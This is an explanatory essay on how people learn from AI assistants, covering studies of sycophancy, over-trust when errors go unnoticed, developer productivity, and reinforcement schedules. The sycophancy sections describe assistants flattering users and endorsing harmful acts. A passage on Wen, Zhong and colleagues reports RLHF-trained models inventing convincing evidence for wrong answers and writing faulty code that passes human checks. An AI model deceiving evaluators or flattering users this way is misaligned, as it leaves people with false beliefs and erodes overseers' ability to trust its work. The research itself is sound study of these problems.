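Imagine a learner who thinks two rules equally likely, "even numbers that go up by two" and "any three even numbers". The broad rule is the true one, and say that a fifth of the sequences it produces happen to go up by two. She tells the assistant that her guess is the narrow rule, and it offers 8, 10, 12 as another example. She assumes that the assistant took this at random from what the real rule produces. Bayes' rule then tells her to update like this:

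new odds = old odds × (chance of such an example under the narrow rule / chance under the broad rule)

The narrow rule always produces a sequence that goes up by two, and the broad rule produces one a fifth of the time, so each example multiplies the odds in favour of the narrow rule by five. Her confidence in the narrow rule rises from 50% to 83%, then 96%, then 99%. The examples and her arithmetic were correct, but she wrongly assumed that the assistant chose the examples without regard to her guess. Three examples picked at random from the broad rule would have had a 99% chance of including at least one that didn't fit the narrow rule.

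Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that, across a population of such learners, the conversations bring average beliefs no closer to the truth but make each learner more confident in her initial guess.

They then ran the puzzle with 557 people and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The true rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, people stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

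| Sequences the assistant showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random ones that fit the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Ones that fit the true rule but broke the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Ones that fit both the true rule and the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever it chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default assistant, which was not told to flatter anyone, performed much like the one told to confirm every guess. Another version was told to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. So the choice of examples probably kept people from finding the rule, and praise probably played little part.

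The puzzle took about five minutes and nobody had anything at stake. The study also had no group that worked without an assistant, so although people did worse with the default assistant's examples than with random ones, we don't know whether they would have done better alone.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include people who decided alone, and few experts expected their result. They gave each of 1,500 participants ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an assistant or went straight to the final decision.

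The assistant was sycophantic by the study's measures. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when it supported the user's leaning, and it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. But it still moved people away from their first leaning. Compared with deciding alone, using the assistant narrowed the gap between the choices of people who had started on opposite sides by 0.22 standard deviations. In decisions with a right answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann had asked to predict the effect, 82% expected the gap to widen.

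A second version of the assistant had instructions to be even more sycophantic. The added sycophancy weakened the pull towards the middle, but people who used this version ended up about as far apart as people who had decided alone.

This is probably because the assistant still mentioned things people had overlooked. Someone who leans towards giving a stranger nothing probably knows the reasons for keeping the money, so she learns little from hearing them again, but a single argument for generosity may be new to her. In the number puzzle, people needed the unwelcome examples, which the default assistant seems to have rarely supplied. Whether a sycophantic assistant misleads people may therefore depend less on its tone than on whether it gives them any inconvenient information.

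People can also pick up a bias they didn't start with. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested this in *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025). In one experiment, people judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad on average, and they called slightly over half of the groups sad. An algorithm trained on these judgements exaggerated the bias, answering "sad" about 65% of the time. New participants then judged each group of faces before seeing the algorithm's answer, and over time their own answers drifted towards "sad". The algorithm wasn't a chatbot and didn't flatter anyone, but people learned its bias just by seeing its answers repeatedly. The same could happen with any assistant whose answers lean one way.

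### When does agreement make people overconfident?

More confidence is a problem only if it rises more than accuracy does. This clearly happened in the number puzzle, where people using the default assistant became more confident but only 5.9% of them found the rule. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, confidence in decisions with a right answer rose by 0.14 standard deviations, but accuracy also rose, so at least some of the extra confidence may have been justified.

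Personal disputes are harder to judge because there is often no right answer to check against. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 models with human judgements. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48% more often than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time. These rates cover only answers that took a clear side, which for the median model was 885 out of 3,027. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts where the forum's verdict was yes, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. On statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the endorsement rate was 47%.

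Three experiments then tested how this affects people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things.

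| Experiment | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects are differences between people who got agreeing replies and people who got disapproving ones. Neither the tone of the replies nor labelling them as written by an AI or a human altered these effects, although people rated a reply more highly when they thought a human had written it. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had got disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had got agreeing ones.

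In their October 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues reported two experiments with 1,604 participants and said the models affirmed users 50% more than humans did. The version that *Science* published in March 2026 added the experiment with the labels, bringing the total to 2,405 participants, and changed the overall figure to 49%. The effects in the original two experiments are the same in both versions.

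Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral assistant in these experiments because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from agreement making people surer and how much from disapproval making them reconsider. Nobody knows who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people who felt more in the right may have been correct.

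Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did build a neutral assistant, by having a second model strip validating language from its answers. In a test with 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with an agreeing assistant didn't lead people to blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than discussing it with a neutral one. Blaming the other person isn't quite the same as feeling in the right, but the result suggests that a good part of the gap in the earlier experiments came from the disapproving replies.

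*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, in which brief chats with a sycophantic assistant made political views more extreme and more certain. Chats with a disagreeable assistant had the opposite effect. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 people discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The assistant was told to validate their views, to question them, or neither, and a control group talked to it about cats and dogs. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the ordinary models in this research had no effect on attitudes, so the shifts came from assistants that the researchers had made more agreeable or more critical.

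In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested two versions of the sycophantic assistant, one that gave facts supporting the user's side and one that gave validation without facts. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while the validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the chat. This fits the number puzzle, where selected examples misled people without any flattery. The experiment also separates the information in an answer from the reward, which were hard to tell apart in the case of Allen and his mentor's praise.

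Several comparisons have found that people gain little or no extra confidence from an assistant's agreement. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss topics such as the four-day week with one of four assistants. Confidence rose slightly on average, and neither the rise nor the share of discussions that changed people's opinions (about 37% overall) differed significantly between the accuracy-first, ordinary and sycophantic assistants. The clearest difference involved correction, with confidence falling in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant and 3.6% with the ordinary one, although the overall test across all four assistants narrowly missed significance. With about 50 people per assistant, the study could easily have missed small effects. Ibrahim and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger group. People felt more certain after talking to an agreeing assistant than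 to a challenging one, but no more certain than after talking to a neutral one.

Together, these results show fairly clearly that people become less confident when an assistant challenges them. There is less evidence that an assistant that agrees with them makes them more confident than an ordinary or neutral one would, except when it also controls which facts they see.

The evidence on self-image is also mixed. Rathje and colleagues found that people rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking to a sycophantic assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind after three weeks of conversations about personal problems, compared with the neutral assistant.

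### Do people learn to seek validation?

People tend to rate a validating assistant highly. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated agreeing replies 9–15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return with similar questions. In Naveed and Fain's discussions, the accuracy-first assistant averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic one, although it had been instructed to be respectful. The instructions changed both tone and agreement, so people may have disliked the assistant's tone more than its disagreement.

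People don't always prefer a more sycophantic assistant, though. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the ordinary assistant and the two sycophantic versions. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, whose answers could determine which chatbot they got, found the extra-sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. There were weaker signs that they were also less willing to use it again. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled assistants, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, but the alternatives were a challenging assistant and one without its usual warmth. People seem to dislike losing validation more than they want extra. If so, a company that trains on ratings would have a reason to keep its assistant agreeable, but less reason to make it fawning.

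People can like validation without having learned to seek it. Learning would make the preference grow with experience, which a single chat can't show. Ibrahim and colleagues provide the best evidence so far, from a study of 1,364 people. Some had no AI, and the rest had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks with an agreeing, neutral or challenging GPT-4o. The researchers chose problems in which the user might be doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help a friend, where empty validation could do harm.

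Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take such problems to the assistant and to people close to them. The preference for people was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. This small difference appeared early and persisted. The sycophantic group's feeling of being understood by the assistant also grew faster than the neutral group's, although the assistant remembered nothing between conversations.

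The early difference in preference looks more like a quick judgment of the assistant than a habit that strengthens with each conversation. The growing sense of being understood fits gradual learning better, but feeling understood may or may not lead people to use the assistant more. Participants also had to talk to the assistant on a schedule, so the obvious next step is to measure whether they would open it more often by choice.

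An assistant's agreement may also change how people see those around them. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, people who had just talked to the sycophantic assistant expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the problem, and felt less need to talk about it further. Over the three weeks, the sycophantic group reported slightly lower satisfaction with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but spent no less time with other people. If this continued for years, an assistant could make people less drawn to friends who might tell them they are wrong, though the evidence so far is only a small difference in reported satisfaction after three weeks.

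### How long do the effects last?

Most of these measurements come from the minutes after a chat. Straight after the conversation, Cheng and colleagues asked participants about repairing a relationship, but they didn't check a month later whether anyone had apologised. Batista and Griffiths recorded confidence while participants were still working on the puzzle. None of the researchers followed up the next day to see whether participants still held a mistaken belief after sleeping on it or arguing with a friend.

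Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for the longest time, three weeks. Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the 12 conversations. The shift towards the assistant as an adviser lasted all three weeks, but the conversations continued throughout. The researchers reported no follow-up after the conversations stopped, so their results don't show whether any learned preference would fade or last.

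An assistant's correction can still affect what people believe months later. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had an assistant argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. An assistant that argued for the theories might have an equally lasting effect, but finding out would also require measuring beliefs two months later.

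## How do people learn how much to rely on an assistant?

People also form beliefs about the assistant. If Ruth copies a worksheet from it and gets full marks, she will probably copy the next one. If her teacher catches an invented quotation in her essay, she may start checking quotations or stop asking for them. Reliance can follow the same prediction-error rule as other learned behaviour, rising after better-than-expected results and falling after worse ones.

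The rule leads to an accurate expectation only if the learner sees the results. Users of an assistant often can't tell whether an answer was right. A wrong date, for example, looks the same as a right one, and an error they don't notice can't lower their trust.

### Why an assistant can seem more accurate than it is

Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time and its user notices half of its errors. Of every 100 answers, 10 are wrong and she notices 5 of them. She takes the other 5 to be correct, so the assistant appears to be right 95% of the time. If she notices only a quarter of the errors, it appears to be right 97.5% of the time, although it is no more accurate than before. In general,

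apparent accuracy = 1 − (error rate × share of errors noticed)

More experience doesn't correct a user's mistake. Her expectation of the assistant's accuracy settles near its apparent accuracy, so after a thousand answers she will be very sure of an incorrect estimate.

A less accurate assistant can earn more trust when its errors are harder to notice. If an assistant is right 85% of the time, but its errors are so plausible that a user notices only a fifth of them, it appears to be right 97% of the time. The user would prefer it to a more accurate assistant whose more obvious mistakes make it look 95% accurate.

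People also tend to check less as they come to trust a system. Suppose this user first checks every answer, and checking catches half of the errors. Later she checks every second answer, so she catches only a quarter of all errors. The accuracy she observes rises from 95% to 97.5%, which seems to justify checking even less, but the errors she misses rise from 5 to 7.5 in every 100 answers. She could avoid this illusion by counting only the answers she checked, because she would still find errors in 5% of them. But it is easy to count an unchecked answer as a success if it causes no trouble.

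In 1993 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied this kind of complacency with a flight simulation. Participants had to steer and manage fuel while an automated system dealt with engine faults, and they were supposed to step in when it missed one. Those whose automation had constant reliability noticed far fewer of its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. People did much better when watching the automation was their only job, so having other tasks was part of the problem. People who use an assistant to save time usually have other tasks too.

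People can also discover errors too late to learn much from them. Ruth copied a sign error on Wednesday, but her teacher might return the sheet a week later, after the assistant has helped her with several other tasks that seemed to go well. In a workplace, the person who finds the error may not be the person who relied on the assistant. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied programming at 718 firms as they adopted AI tools. Programmers produced more code, but after firms adopted agents, which carry out longer tasks on their own, colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for revision. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, the amount of code rose by 30% and the average review time rose from 7 days to more than 10, with no statistically significant increase in finished software. Chen and Stratton measured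 output rather than trust, but their data suggest how a programmer could learn that an agent is fast without learning about the mistakes a reviewer finds.

### How people respond to errors they notice

When people see an error, they can lose too much trust. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 paper. Their participants predicted outcomes such as how well business students would do, and could base their pay on the forecasts of a statistical model or of a person. Participants who had first seen how the model's forecasts turned out were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. In a 2018 follow-up, people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

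In experiments that Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore published in 2019, participants gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. People can have this preference and still lose more trust in an algorithm than in a person after a mistake, if they expect software to be very reliable and are surprised when it fails. Under the prediction-error rule, the same mistake lowers trust more when expectations are higher.

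Experiments with question-answering systems have also found that some errors do more damage than others. In a 2023 study by Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues, people played a betting game in which they saw a system's answers alongside its stated confidence and decided how far to trust each one. A few wrong answers with high confidence damaged people's trust and their results in the game, and both recovered very slowly.

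The participants in these experiments learned whether each answer was right, but chatbot users usually have to judge from the answer itself. In a study published in 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers from language models and asked how likely each was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates improved when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's actual confidence.

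A person can trust the same assistant too little for some tasks and too much for others. Someone who sees it miscount the letters in a word might stop using it for arithmetic it does well, but keep accepting its medical explanations because she has never caught a mistake in one.

### When training makes errors harder to notice

The share of errors that people notice also depends on how the developer trained the model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two models of about 7 billion weights each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. For the passage questions, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on users' choices in Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two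 simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

The researchers then asked 45 people to judge answers from before and after the training, without telling them which were which. They had three minutes for each passage question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and training reward | Rise in share of answers people accepted | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
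|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. With the Chatbot Arena reward, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 47% to 70%. After training, the first model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The second wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the tests people wrote to check them. People hadn't become lazier, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

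When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from rewarding answers that people or simple tests would approve, whether or not they were correct.

Reviewers of the study's code later disputed this result on the forum LessWrong, arguing that bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and didn't reproduce the effect. The percentages in the table are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. Later experiments by Williams and colleagues and by Shapira and colleagues do support the more general idea that rewards based on approval can favour a false answer, but neither group measured whether real people notice fewer errors after such training.

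### Can people tell how much time an assistant saves?

People also rely on assistants to work faster, but it may be hard for them to tell whether they do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI.

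Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%.

These developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. But they misjudged the difference AI made, and experience of the work hardly changed their minds. A likely reason is that nobody does the same task twice. A developer who finishes in two hours with AI never sees how long the task would have taken without it, so she has no prediction error to learn from. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and less tiring work may feel quicker.

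Becker and colleagues warn against generalising the slowdown to all programmers. The developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. AI may help more with small new projects or unfamiliar code. The tools dated from early 2025, and the researchers expected better ones to speed up even this kind of work.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting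 used to Uber.

In this experiment's raw results, ten developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. Both results point to a speed-up, but neither rules out zero effect. METR (2026) thinks the true benefit is probably larger, because the experiment is missing the developers and tasks that people expected AI to help most. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it easier for developers to refuse to take part. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

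The refusals show how much these developers valued the tools, but not whether they were right about the time saved. They may simply have found unaided work unpleasant. Someone who always works with AI can also no longer compare how long tasks take with and without it.

A later survey suggests that people believe the gains are very large. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded. Speed can increase more than value when people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise do, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that hardly needs one.

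METR doubts that these answers are accurate. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and they may have been unusually keen on AI. METR also looked closely at seven people who said on at least two questions that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that they lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed. If so, learning about a measured result can correct a belief that has persisted despite daily experience.

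### What happens when people hand over personal decisions?

A programmer can check an assistant's code by running it, but someone who asks whether to leave a partner has no comparable way to test the advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched for cases in which relying on Claude, Anthropic's assistant, could lead people to believe false things, judge by values that aren't their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

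The study covered 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In a check, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard for a four-level scale.

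The ratings measure potential for harm. A conversation counts as severe if, for example, the assistant confirms a delusion or the user hands over decisions in many areas of life. Anthropic gives the approximate rates in its summary of the research.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
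| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In about 1 in 2,500 conversations, people showed severe dependence, saying, for example, that they couldn't get through the day without the assistant.

In the cases about actions, users typically asked what to say to a romantic interest or family member, accepted the assistant's wording with few or no changes, and came back for the next message. They mostly sought this help themselves and rarely objected to it. Each accepted message could be a small success that makes the next request more likely, but the researchers studied single conversations and couldn't follow a person's habits over time.

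Actual harm was harder to find. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and to have done something they regretted in about 1 in 5,600. These are probably underestimates, because many people who regret taking advice never tell the assistant.

Sharma and colleagues looked for changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. That was about when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise was gradual, so the new models can't fully explain it. Personal topics became more common in the sample, but the rate of moderate or severe potential also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to discuss their problems.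 Better models may also have given people fewer ordinary failures to complain about, leaving a larger share of personal conversations among those they rated. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher proportion of thumbs up than average. When there were signs that the harm had happened, the proportion was below average if users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, but still above average if they seemed to have accepted a false belief.

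The noticed-error formula would predict this, because people who regret sending a message have noticed a bad outcome, while people who have taken on a false belief usually haven't. But the low ratings in the first group are partly a result of the method, because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify that group. Ratings also cover whole conversations, so they don't show that users liked the potentially harmful part, or that they would have liked a more careful answer less.

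Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would encourage disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 respond to each one 32 times, and scored the responses with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Selecting the highest-scoring responses barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. This reward model was therefore probably safer than raw thumbs-up ratings would have been, but it did little to discourage such answers.

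### When is heavy reliance reasonable?

Relying on an assistant can still be sensible even if it sometimes makes mistakes. Someone who would get 70% of a set of questions right alone does better by accepting the answers of an assistant that gets 90% right. She relies on it too much in the cases where she acts on a wrong answer, but her general policy is still good. Judging her only by those errors would be like judging Dietvorst and colleagues' statistical model only by its worst forecasts.

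It can also be sensible to leave answers unchecked. Suppose a check takes 3 minutes and reveals half of all errors, the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, and a missed error takes 20 minutes to put right. The average time that a check saves is

error rate × share of errors noticed × cost of an error = 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1 minute

so checking isn't worth the time. If a missed error takes two hours to put right, a check saves 6 minutes on average and is worth making. This is where a false impression of accuracy does its damage. A user who believes that the assistant is wrong only 2.5% of the time will put the saving at 1.5 minutes and skip the check.

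People can have good reason to hand over a lot of work if the assistant is accurate, errors are easy to fix, or their own time is better spent elsewhere. The developer who faced twenty hours of work without AI and two with it had a strong reason to refuse METR's terms, if the estimate was right. Losing an old skill doesn't always matter, either. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They don't count this as disempowerment, because the person can still see the world accurately and act on their own values. They also note that deferring to others' judgement can be appropriate, as when children follow their parents' guidance.

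The case for delegation weakens when other people have to deal with the errors, as code reviewers do, or when the user needs the skill to tell good answers from bad ones. It also depends on what the work is for. A company that pays for a program wants the program, but nobody needs Ruth's worksheet answers because her teacher already has them. Copying them is therefore over-reliance, even if every one is right.

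## How do people adapt to intermittent rewards?

Intermittent rewards follow some instances of a behaviour but not others. A user gets them when an assistant solves some of her problems and fails at others. Psychologists have studied such rewards since the 1930s, mostly in rats and pigeons, and many popular claims about gambling, phones and social media come from that work. Some of the findings also hold for people, but people form beliefs about why a reward did or didn't come, and those beliefs can change what they do next.

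### The four basic schedules

A reinforcement schedule is the rule that determines which responses earn a reward. As Silveira, Siqueira and colleagues (2021) explain in *Modeling VI and VDRL feedback functions*, the rule can depend on the number of responses (a ratio schedule), on elapsed time (an interval schedule) or on both. The requirement can be fixed or vary around an average. On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available after some time, and the next response collects it.

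Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner described the behaviour that each schedule produces in their 1957 book *Schedules of Reinforcement*, working largely with pigeons that pecked at a disc for grain.

| Schedule | What earns a reward | Everyday example | Typical pattern in animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | A set number of responses | Pay for every tenth basket of fruit | A pause after each reward, then a fast run |
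| Variable ratio | A number of responses that varies around an average | Selling door to door | Fast, steady responding with little pausing |
| Fixed interval | The first response after a set time | Checking for marks that a teacher posts every Friday | Few responses at first, then more as the time approaches |
| Variable interval | The first response after a time that varies | Checking for a friend's reply | Steady responding at a moderate rate |

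Animals respond faster on variable-ratio schedules than on variable-interval ones, and they have good reason to. If one response in 20 pays on average, 10 responses a minute earn 0.5 rewards and 60 earn 3. Now suppose that a reward becomes available after a minute on average, and that the animal responds at random moments. Then

rewards per minute = 1 / (average wait for a reward to become available + average gap between responses)

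with both times in minutes. Ten responses a minute earn 1 / (1 + 0.1) = 0.91 rewards, and 60 earn 0.98, so six times the effort brings only 8% more reward. Someone who checks her messages more often will likewise see a reply sooner, but her friend won't write it any sooner.

Slot machines use a kind of variable-ratio schedule called random ratio, in which every play has the same chance of winning. On a machine that pays one play in ten, the average wait for a win is ten plays, but about 12% of waits last more than 20, and there is no upper limit. Ferster and Skinner made their variable schedules by scrambling a chosen list of values, so the wait always had an upper limit. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* (James, O'Malley and Tunney, 2016) reports that studies comparing the two kinds have found no clear difference in behaviour.

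### Why behaviour can outlast its rewards

When a reward stops for good, the behaviour that earned it usually declines, which psychologists call extinction. In many experiments, behaviour that was rewarded only some of the time continues for longer after rewards stop than behaviour that was rewarded every time. This is called the partial-reinforcement extinction effect. It is surprising because one might expect an animal that was always rewarded to have the strongest expectation of another reward, and so to persist longest.

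The simple prediction-error rule wrongly predicts that an animal rewarded intermittently will give up sooner than one rewarded every time, because it starts with a lower expectation of reward. If a behaviour always earns a reward worth 1, the expectation settles at 1. If it earns that reward a quarter of the time, the expectation settles around 0.25. Once rewards stop, a learning rate of 0.3 means that each failure cuts the expectation by 30%. After five failures, the first expectation has fallen to 0.17 and the second to 0.04. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* notes that researchers have long known that models of this family don't explain the findings on extinction.

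Another explanation is that it is harder to notice when intermittent rewards have stopped. If a printer has always worked, a single failure suggests that it is broken. But a printer that works one time in four has a 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, chance of failing ten times in a row even if nothing about it has changed. Someone who uses it a hundred times has a nearly 80% chance of seeing at least one such run. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* calls this the discrimination account, in which partial reward makes extinction harder to tell apart from training.

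The rarer the reward, the longer a run of failures has to be before it is surprising:

| Share of responses that earn a reward | Failures in a row needed before such a run has a probability below 5% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 |
| 70% | 3 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 25% | 11 |
| 10% | 29 |

How much a run of failures should change someone's mind depends on how often she succeeded before and what she already believed. Suppose a printer used to work a quarter of the time, and she thought there was a 1% chance that it had just broken for good. After ten failures, Bayes' rule raises that chance to only 15%, so trying again is reasonable. If the printer used to work half the time, the same ten failures would raise it to 91%.

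Another account is based on missed rewards instead of failed attempts. *Affective–associative two-process theory* explains that an animal used to frequent rewards misses more expected rewards with each failure. If it gives up after missing five, it will stop after five failures when every response used to be rewarded, and after 20 when one in four was. This account leads to a similar prediction without assuming that the animal works out whether anything has changed.

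The psychologist Abram Amsel used frustration to explain why animals persist after intermittent rewards. *Frustrative nonreward*, a review by Green, Leibenluft and colleagues (2026), describes an early example of such frustration from the 1920s, when monkeys that expected a banana and found lettuce rejected the lettuce, which they would normally eat, and sometimes turned on the experimenter. *How to Improve Behavioral Parent and Teacher Training for Children with ADHD* sets out Amsel's theory. An animal that has learned to expect a reward feels frustrated when none comes. It then begins to expect frustration as well as reward, and is torn between carrying on and giving up. If carrying on is still sometimes rewarded, the animal learns to persist despite the frustration. An animal that has always been rewarded hasn't learned this, so it gives up sooner when rewards stop.

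In the 1960s, John Capaldi proposed that memory explains why animals rewarded intermittently keep trying after the rewards stop. In his account, a rat that gets nothing on one run through a maze and food on the next learns to run when it remembers a failure. Once the food stops altogether, the rat has many failures to remember, and each is a cue to run again. The order of rewarded and unrewarded attempts should therefore matter, because a failure becomes a cue only if a reward follows it.

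Each theory has some support. Drugs that reduce anxiety weaken the effect in rats, as Amsel's theory predicts. But the effect can also appear after only a few training trials, when an animal has had little time to form an expectation that could be frustrated. The effect may well involve more than one process.

Some experiments that seemed to show that intermittent rewards make animals more persistent also lowered the rate of reward. If half of an animal's attempts go unrewarded and everything else stays the same, the animal gets half as many rewards per minute, and the slower rate might be what makes it persist. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* describes a way to separate unpredictability from rate in mice. A 12-second signal that leads to food half the time gives as much food per second of signal as a 24-second signal that always does. Two of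 the paper's experiments found no increase in persistence after food stopped, and the paper notes that earlier demonstrations in mice hadn't controlled the rate. Unpredictability may therefore contribute less to persistence than the classic experiments suggest.

### Do people persist in the same way?

Lloyd Humphreys reported the effect in people in 1939. He trained them to blink at a signal by following it with a puff of air to the eye, either every time or on a random half of trials. After the puffs stopped, people who had received them half the time kept blinking at the signal for longer than those who had received them every time. A puff of air isn't a reward, but Humphreys found a similar pattern when he asked people to guess whether one light would follow another. Once the second light stopped appearing, people who had always seen it soon stopped predicting it, while those who had seen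 it half the time continued for longer.

In the 1950s, Donald Lewis and Carl Duncan let people play a slot machine for money. The smaller the share of plays that had paid out, the longer people tended to keep playing after the payouts stopped.

James and colleagues tested this again with 122 people, mostly students. Players could gamble or skip on each turn of a simulated slot machine. A win paid 20p on average and a loss cost 3p. The machine paid out on 70% of gambles for some people and 30% for others. Once players had won £10, the researchers stopped all wins without telling them and recorded how often they gambled over the next 50 turns. They also varied the pause between turns. The table shows the researchers' statistical model estimates of how many times a player with average impulsivity and depression scores would gamble.

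| Earlier share of wins | Three-second pause | Ten-second pause |
|---|---|---|
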